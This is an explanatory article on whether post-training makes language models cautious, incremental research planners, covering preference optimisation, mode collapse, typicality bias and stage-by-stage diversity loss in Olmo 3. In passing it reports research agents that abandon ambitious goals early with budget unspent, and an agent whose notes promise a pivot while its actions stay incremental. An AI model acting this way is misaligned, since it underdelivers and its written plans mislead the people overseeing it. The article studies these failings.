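# Whether post-training makes language models conservative and risk-averse research planners

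## What post-training is, and four reasons a model might propose a safe research plan

Developers train large language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini in two phases. They first train a neural network to predict text, using trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and code. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the same network further to follow instructions, answer helpfully, avoid harm and succeed at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

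Companies and universities now also run these models as research agents, which propose experiments, carry them out and decide what to try next. The agents' ideas are often incremental. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared them with human-written research and found them more concentrated and closer to the papers they started from, even though the prompts had asked for novel or high-impact work. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because a model rewarded for pleasing raters, taking care and passing tests might come to favour research that is nearly certain to work. But a safe plan can have several causes, and post-training might contribute to only some of them.

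### From base model to assistant

The first phase produces a base model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Truth and usefulness matter only so far as they make text easier to predict. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point to textbooks that print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model trained on such books may complete a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong, which is a good prediction of how the text would continue.

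Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions with example responses, mark where the instruction ends and the response begins, and carry on with next-token training, except that now only the response counts. For an instruction x and a response with tokens y₁ … y_T, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token. The model learns to imitate answers that do what the instruction asked.

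Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgments and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. When the response is a research plan, the judge normally rates the written plan before anyone has run the experiment.

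Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's attempts with a program instead of a judge. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that when every training prompt has a clear automatic check, developers don't need a reward model, whose errors could swamp the training signal. The checker typically returns r = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training maximises the average score, E[r(x, y)], over the model's own attempts y. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With pass-or-fail scores, E[r] is the probability of passing, and it doesn't take into account how much a pass is worth. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also states that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes.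 Both limits matter when the attempts are research ideas, which researchers have already begun to improve by running them as experiments and feeding back the results.

Training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 56 days, 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Post-training the smaller "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

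### What a model does when it plans research

A research agent proposes directions, chooses among them and decides when to stop. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent can propose far more candidates than it can run, so progress depends largely on which ones get computing time.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) isolates that choice. Its prompts give a model a research goal, the hypotheses tested so far with their results, and two possible next directions. One project had trained agents to search biomedical papers, and the model had to choose between giving those agents better tools, such as the ability to follow citations, and having human experts approve or redirect their decisions.

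Other tests give the model a research problem and measure how well it designs successive experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model designs the next one, until 40 hours of GPU time run out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that time as the best human expert on each task. So the strongest models can design experiments very well. But because the benchmark provides the problem, they could still be timid when choosing one themselves.

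Stopping is harder to study, and agents can stop too early or too late. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. The prompts in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) warn agents against both staying stuck in one class of methods and switching to a new direction after a few unexplained failures.

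### The safe project and the better one

Suppose an agent can pursue one of two projects. Project A has a 95% chance of a result worth 1. Project B has a 5% chance of a result worth 40. Multiplying chance by worth gives the expected value:

A: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95  
B: 0.05 × 40 = 2

A planner that picks A here has made a conservative plan, meaning it has chosen a high chance of some success over a less certain plan with a higher expected value. Picking a small, safe experiment is sensible, not conservative, when nothing better is available.

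*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also uses expected value as its standard, defining good taste as picking the option with the higher expected outcome before any evidence is in. B fails nineteen times out of twenty, so a doctoral student with a single project might sensibly choose A. The case for B is stronger for someone who can run many projects. Twenty independent projects like B have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), which is worth 40, whereas twenty like A can yield at most 20 in total.

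A model might choose A because it is risk-averse, meaning that it estimates the odds correctly and still prefers the surer payoff. Economists describe this with a utility function that grows more slowly than the payoff. If utility is the square root of the payoff, A has an expected utility of 0.95 and B has 0.05 × √40, or about 0.32.

The model may instead consider only how likely a plan is to succeed and ignore how valuable the success would be. It would then choose a plan with a 95% chance of success over one with a 5% chance, however much more the second could achieve. This looks like risk aversion, but a risk-averse planner would also weigh the size of each success. A pass-or-fail reward would teach a model to plan this way if what it learned on test questions carried over to research.

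A planner can also have sound values and bad forecasts. If it puts B's chance of success at 2%, B is worth only 0.8, and A is the right choice given that estimate. The break-even point is just under 2.4%, so a small error in estimating a low probability is enough to reverse the decision. A model may also pick A without ever rejecting B, because it only came up with projects like A.

A series of prompts can separate these explanations, which a single choice of A cannot do. The table shows what a planner with exactly one of the four faults would choose as the prompt changes. The risk-averse planner is the square-root planner described above.

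| What the prompt does | B never came up | Underrates B's odds | Risk-averse | Counts successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a project | A | A | A | A |
| Describes A and B without figures | B | A | A | A |
| Adds the true odds and payoffs | B | B | A | A |
| Also raises B's payoff from 40 to 400 | B | B | B | A |
| Also asks for the highest chance × payoff | B | B | B | B |

At a payoff of 400, the square-root planner scores B at 0.05 × 20 = 1, just above A's 0.95, while the success counter still scores B at 5% and A at 95%. The bottom row assumes that the model follows the instruction. A real model may have several of these faults at once, and it may behave differently when a prompt turns a research decision into arithmetic. The table also omits a plain request to be bold, which might sway a risk-averse model but won't help much if the model never produces the bold idea.

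An experiment with a gambling game shows why it is useful to vary the prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is flipped until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. Each possible n adds one dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet people offer only small sums. The models did too. At the higher of two randomness settings, 26 of 28 gave finite bids, with a median of $10. These bids resemble ordinary risk aversion, but a risk-averse player would bid less for a worse game. When the researchers capped the game at 20 flips, which makes it strictly worse, 26 of 28 models moved to its exact expected value, $21. A steady dislike of risk therefore doesn't explain the low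 first bids. Huang and colleagues mention a learned habit of naming modest numbers as one possible explanation.

### Hedged wording and cautious choice

Models also sound cautious, but cautious wording doesn't make a plan conservative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines a hedge as a word or phrase that softens a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". A model that recommends project B with six caveats has hedged its description of the plan, but the conservative plan would be to recommend A, even with complete confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people also hedge for social reasons, such as protecting their credibility in case they turn out to be wrong.

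Hedges are a poor guide even to a model's reliability. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which left 75.3% of wrong answers with no hedge. Using the models' wording to tell wrong answers from right ones scored 0.56 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The models were answering questions, not writing research plans, so these figures do not apply directly to planning.

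Research logs show that what an agent writes can differ from what it chooses to do. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. Late in the run, the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation on its existing design. When reviewers criticised the research design of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents added caveats to the findings and kept going in the same direction. Scoring the first log for bold language, or the second for careful language, would have revealed little about the plans.

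### The causal question

The question is whether the same base network would have planned more boldly without post-training, or with a different kind of post-training. The comparison has to keep the prompt, tools and working rules fixed.

An easily overlooked reason is the set of rules the agent works under. The agent in the hundred-experiment run had to keep a change if it beat the current best design and discard it otherwise. Any planner that follows such a rule will look incremental, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's small steps to it. They attribute the rest to the model itself, because after a bold change failed conspicuously, the agent made only minor changes for several turns, even though the rules allowed another bold attempt. We can't tell from one run of one model whether that habit came from post-training or from the base model's training text.

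Comparing checkpoints, the saved copies of one model after each stage of training, can show whether post-training makes a model propose safer plans. Karouzos and colleagues used this method to study how much a model's answers vary, and found far less variety in the fully post-trained models than in the base. Their 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 include the base model, three successive stages each of the "Think" and "Instruct" versions, and six "RL-Zero" models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. If all 13 were given the prompts in the table, a shift from B to A between two stages would point to the training in between. The RL-Zero models would cover the "different kind" half of the question, as would models deliberately trained to have a particular risk attitude, which *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) attempts with written constitutions. But few developers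 publish the necessary checkpoints; *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names only OLMo, Instella and Llama 3.1.

Even this comparison is less reliable at the step from base model to SFT. A base model that receives the question "A or B?" may just continue the text instead of answering, which Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound. A change at that step could therefore reflect a new attitude to risk, or only that the model has started answering the question. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem. The choices of purely pretrained models fitted none of the standard utility functions it tried, so there was no clear baseline risk attitude. A base model may also have already been trained on instruction data, as with Olmo 3, where Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and reasoning traces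 into the last part of base training. Comparisons between later stages, such as SFT and DPO, are less affected by these problems.

The caution may also come from the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo and T5. One of the biases they measured was the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original fine-tuning had moved it from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. After the swap, it stayed negative in most OLMo-based models and positive in most T5-based models, so its direction followed the base model rather than the fine-tuning data. The experiment covered only instruction data and did not test preference training or RLVR.

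Comparing models with human researchers can't show whether post-training causes caution, because the two differ in far more than post-training. Humans also don't provide a fixed standard of boldness. When Trehan and Chopra gave part of their test to ten people, 61% of the choices matched the direction that the original authors had recommended. *IdeaTaste* (2026) stresses that published papers record what a research community chose to do, which may not be what was most worth doing. In that study, experts blindly compared AI proposals that didn't match the human choices with human papers that didn't match the AI choices. They judged the AI proposals less likely to succeed, which is the opposite of what excessive caution should produce.

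## How training on human preferences favours typical proposals

Preference training could narrow the range of plans a model proposes even if no rater asked for caution. If raters slightly prefer familiar-looking answers, optimising for their preferences can make the model give such answers almost every time. It is less clear that the familiar plans are also the safe ones.

### From comparisons to a new distribution

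In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the standard formula that links those scores to the raters' choices:

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that 80% will choose the higher-scoring answer when the scores differ by about 1.4.

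A language model trained only to raise its score could drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model, so developers add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the same model before preference training. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β sets the size of the charge. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that the trained model gives. The best possible solution is

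π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. So each answer starts from its reference probability, which training multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO has the same optimum.

Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose one plan scores 0.1 higher than another, so that raters would pick it only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other plan's by 2.7. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for RLHF and DPO. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also consider β = 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning. At that value, the factor exceeds 10⁴³.

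### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

Slocum and colleagues apply this to raters who disagree. If a share p of them prefers y and the rest prefer y′, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). For two answers that were equally likely under the reference model, the optimum favours y by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β) to 1.

With 80% of raters on one side and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the trained model giving the majority's answer are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, which means it gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. With a 55% majority, it does so 88% of the time. At β = 0.01, it gives the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is only 55%.

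The paper illustrates this drawback with geometry. If 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometric arguments and 40% use coordinates, a model trained on those preferences may try classical arguments again and again on a problem that only coordinates can solve. A research agent that samples twenty plans could likewise keep proposing the common approach when only a less common one would work.

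Some amplification of the majority's preference is useful, though, because it filters out individual mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Amplification becomes a problem when the minority was right or when both answers were good.

### The pull of familiar text

Majorities need not form around quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people also prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the log-probability of an answer under a base model as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

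r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

leaving out a noise term that cancels. Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their reference probabilities to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability from the rarer answers to the common ones. Take three equally good research plans:

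| | Reference model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Plan 2 | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Plan 3 | 20% | 11% | 1% |

Twenty samples from the reference model have a 99% chance of including Plan 3 at least once, compared with about 17% at γ = 5.

Plan 3 could still become as likely as Plan 1 by being better, but typicality bias increases how much better it has to be. It needs a true-reward advantage of (α + β) × log(50/20). With β = 0.1 and no typicality bias, it must be good enough that 52% of raters would prefer it to Plan 1. With α = 0.4, which gives γ = 5, it must be good enough that 61% of unbiased raters would prefer it.

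To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. However, most of those datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and one was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

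A typical answer may be clearer or more complete than a less typical one that is equally correct, and a rater who calls it more helpful for that reason is not biased.

The 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 500-token plan and β = 0.1, converting it gives a γ of only about 1.01. That can still matter, because whole plans differ enormously in log-probability. If a standard plan's average log-probability per token is 0.1 higher than an unusual plan's, the estimated bias multiplies the standard plan's probability relative to the unusual one by about 1.8 at β = 0.1, and by about 300 at β = 0.01. The 92% in the table illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any real model.

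### Narrow by design

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective can favour a narrow set of answers even with perfect data and unlimited computing. One reason is the exponential factor above, which puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answer when β is small, even if rewards differ only a little.

The other reason applies when two answers have exactly equal rewards. The exponential factor is then 1, so training does not sharpen the distribution between them, and they keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. If a standard plan was fifty times as likely as an equally good but unusual one, it stays fifty times as likely, whatever the value of β.

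This result can also favour the unusual plan. In one of their simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The common answer wins when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is above about 0.13, and the rarer one wins when it is lower. A weak KL penalty therefore makes the outcome depend on the reward rather than inherently favouring conventional plans, and it would produce bold plans if raters rewarded boldness.

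Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising expected reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula partly supports the second account, because removing the penalty would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. But this doesn't answer Slocum and colleagues' narrower complaint that a single number, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model, so developers can't increase one without increasing the other. They propose a separate setting for each.

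*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, the trained model keeps some probability on every option that had some under the reference model. A different prompt could therefore still bring back an unusual plan.

Actual training runs may not end up at the optimum of the textbook objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the usual way of adding the KL penalty in GRPO gives biased gradients, so it does not optimise that objective. Developers also stop training long before it could reach an optimum. Narrowing can also happen without training on preferences. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found it after supervised fine-tuning in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. However, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that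 such fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and data.

### When typical also means safe

In this formula, a plan is typical if the reference model was likely to write it, regardless of the plan's risk. A typical plan may well fail. For years, the standard idea for an Alzheimer's drug was to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, and most of those drugs failed in trials. Few people propose repeating an obscure experiment, although doing so is fairly sure to produce an answer. The formula also measures the probability of text, not of ideas, so a wild idea written in the usual language of grant proposals could count as more typical than a modest idea in odd prose.

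Typicality bias alone would therefore explain a safe choice only when the bolder project never came up. For preference training to explain why a model picks the safe project even when both come up, the training would have to teach the model something about risk or success.

Training on human preferences might favour typical proposals by rewarding helpfulness. Most people who ask a chatbot for help want something that works, so raters reasonably reward clear steps and proven methods. If they judged research plans the same way, they would favour project A, whose 95% chance of success is easy to appreciate on paper, over project B, which mostly looks like a plan that will fail. Raters can tell from the text whether the steps make sense and the budget is realistic, but they can't see a discovery that might follow two years later. The reward model would then learn to score apparent feasibility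 highly, and optimisation would amplify that preference.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), reviewers gave more weight to novelty than to feasibility, the reverse of what this argument requires. The reviewers were 79 researchers in language technology, who wrote 298 reviews of ideas by human experts and by an AI system. Their overall scores rose with novelty (a correlation of 0.73) and excitement (0.85), but had almost nothing to do with feasibility (0.10), meaning how easy an idea would be to carry out. A model trained on these scores would learn to sound exciting. But expected effectiveness also correlated with the overall score (0.64), so the reviewers did care whether an idea would work.

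The same study shows that ideas from a narrow range can look novel. Of the 4,000 initial ideas the AI system generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. Reviewers still gave its selected ideas an average novelty score of 5.6, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas. The experts may not have offered their best ideas, however. The study also did not include a base model, so it can't show whether post-training caused the repetition.

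By contrast, scientists tended to prefer familiar ideas when deciding what they themselves would pursue. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. When a hypothesis resembled their own, they tended to consider it less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt it. Familiar ideas looked safe to these scientists, who cared more about probable truth than about novelty.

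The reviewers were scoring other people's proposals, while Bao's scientists were considering ideas for their own work, where they would lose time and money if an idea failed. Someone who labels chatbot answers for a living has no such stake, and so is more like a reviewer, but probably has less expertise to tell a new idea from a fashionable one. Neither study tested such raters.

Rewarding novelty may not mean giving up feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that experts tend to rate more novel proposals as less feasible, and that none of the five idea-generating methods it compared came first on both. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, however, the correlation between the two ratings was only −0.07. If the trade-off is that weak, raters could reward either quality without making a model's proposals worse on the other.

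### When models do the judging

Developers often use language models as raters, which could reinforce the narrowing if post-training also made those models favour predictable text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that model judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training strengthens that preference. They had two families of small models write short stories and judge pairs of stories at each stage of training.

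Training made the stories 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one case and 24 to 25% in the other, as measured by models from the other family. The judges' preferences barely changed, and by the central estimates none became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story as the better one. The data are still consistent with a shift of about 5 points on the most unequal pairs. This result is evidence against a strong feedback loop, although the test used stories rather than research plans.

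Model judges seem to have a different weakness when they assess research questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that the judges rated model-written questions as highly novel and strongly preferred them to the questions the papers' authors had asked. The judges agreed much better with human views of how obvious a question was when told to assess how narrowly it stuck to its source material. A model trained on the simpler novelty judgments could learn to make small extensions of existing papers sound original. Its plans would then be incremental despite a reward for novelty.

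General-purpose reward models may not consistently favour one kind of research idea. Bao and colleagues tested three leading ones on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The best of them picked the more feasible hypothesis 53% of the time, the more probable one 55% and the more novel one 49%. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained a reward model on biologists' ratings, it picked correctly 62% of the time for feasibility, 67% for probability and 69% for novelty. A reward model can learn to favour either safe or surprising hypotheses, depending on which ratings its developers train it on.

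## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

The theory of preference training predicts less varied answers, but it does not predict how much variety a real model loses, and it does not cover the other stages of post-training. To measure the loss, researchers give the same prompt many times to a base model and to its post-trained versions, and compare how much the answers differ. The tasks range from generating random numbers to writing short stories, but none involves choosing between research projects.

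### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One version came from Meta, Llama's developer, and the other three from Tülu 3, an open training recipe. Of the Tülu 3 versions, one stopped after SFT, one stopped after DPO, and one continued to reinforcement learning.

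In the first test, each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread. Since 7 was also the base models' most common answer, post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

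Predictable models do worse in games against an opponent that can anticipate their moves. In one test, models played hide-and-seek with seven hiding places against a program that could read their probabilities and searched the most likely spot. A player who hides at random escapes 86% of the time, even against this program. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model escaped 76% of the time, the SFT version 53%, and the other three between 31% and 35%. In rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent, the base model lost 49% of rounds and Meta's version lost 67%.

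A narrow range of choices is not, by itself, evidence that a model is risk-averse. Hiding at random is the safe strategy in this game because it guarantees the same odds against any opponent, so a risk-averse player would want to be unpredictable. Post-training narrowed these models' choices and made them easier to beat.

For the last test, the base model, Meta's version and the full Tülu version wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Paid raters compared the poems in pairs, separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but the most pleasant on none and the best-liked on only one. Its most original coffee poem was about adenosine and synapses, while a Tülu poem described a rich aroma at dawn. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly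 at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would push a model towards pleasant poems, although the contest was small, with five poems per model on each topic.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost at each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, maths, factual questions, stories and questions about values. For their main measure of diversity, they used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between all pairs of answers. A score of 0 means that all 16 answers have the same meaning.

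The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (straight from the base) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same three kinds of training but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the example answers for Think's SFT, whereas the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.

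The Think and Instruct lines can't be compared cleanly, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, when it had already lost 62 points. The second round of SFT, on broader data, restored some of the variety, so SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. DPO then took 23 points from Instruct and 4 from Think, which had much less variety left, and the two lines finished almost level.

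Raters' preferences alone don't easily explain the loss of variety during SFT, because SFT comes before anyone has compared the model's answers. Preferences could still matter indirectly, since the models that wrote the example answers had already been through post-training, and a model trained on those answers may learn the same narrow range.

Reinforcement learning may have preserved variety in the RL-Zero models because it changed them very little. On a set of grade-school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, close to the base model's 56%, while Think got 93% and Instruct 80%. The type of reward also mattered. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the ones rewarded for code that ran correctly kept 88%.

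The loss is easy to miss because the answers' wording became more varied even as their meaning narrowed. On the story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone skimming twenty research plans from such a model might not notice that they proposed the same thing, because each was worded differently.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without written-out reasoning, to test whether the reasoning had reduced their diversity. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task. But in their scores for summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The quality of those summaries dropped sharply, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

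The stage that narrows answers most can differ between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, while two sizes of the older OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 language models and found that most of the loss of variety occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in every training sequence with published intermediate stages. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most common one across all models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, and later stages changed it little. Part of that increase comes from the model learning to answer at all.

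### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

Losing variety is an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. To find out how much of the loss was of this kind, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks whose answers a program can check, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones. For example, if training lowers the first score by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, half of the loss is real narrowing, because it also appears among correct answers, and the other half comes from making fewer mistakes.

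The share that was real narrowing varied widely:

| Task | Real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Maths | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The method depends on knowing which answers are right. Nobody can tell which research plans are right until someone has run the experiments, so there is no equivalent figure for planning.

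Less variety can be a good thing on factual questions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and grouped answers whose wording overlapped enough. Answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into an average of 9.3 groups per question, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained one. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a post-trained model correctly answered all ten times that they pass through harmlessly, so more varied answers would have been worse.

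Other post-trained models repeated themselves much less. The single-group rate was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1% for a Mistral model and 0.5% for Tülu 3. In a test with 50 questions, raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced Qwen's rate from 32% to 8%. This measure compares wording, and longer answers can make the same point in more ways, so its results are a poor guide to research plans of a page or more.

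Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than SFT, based mainly on Zephyr, a post-trained Mistral model. Zephyr's single-group rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so both stages seem to have contributed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten responses to each of a set of real, open-ended user requests. On average, the Llama 3 8B base model gave 8.13 distinct responses per request, and the post-trained version gave 2.58. A reward model gave the base model's responses an average quality score of 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the post-trained version's. By this measure, most of the base model's extra variety was of little use to the people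 asking. However, a reward model trained on human preferences may also give good answers lower scores for being unusual.

Olmo 3's stories followed the same pattern. A set of 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge did not favor their stories over the base model's.

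### Convergence in base models

The narrowing might begin before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models already favour certain answers, and that post-training reveals and strengthens this tendency.

The first test used 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, from four Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models at every stage of post-training. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and between 0.81 and 0.84 at the end. The test left out base models, which need special prompts before they will answer, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or the base models already had it. A later test used metaphors to distinguish these possibilities.

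For the metaphor experiments, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors that showed it the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. On average, 39% of the metaphors on a topic used the same image, such as a river for time or a shadow for doubt. The fine-tuning data hadn't taught the model to connect time with rivers, so that preference presumably came from the base model.

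Next, they added a single metaphor on each topic to the training data, using the same instruction that they would later use in the test. The effect depended on how much the model already liked the image:

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of later metaphors using it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth favourite | 1–12% |
| A food, such as "time is a sandwich" | Failed to take hold |

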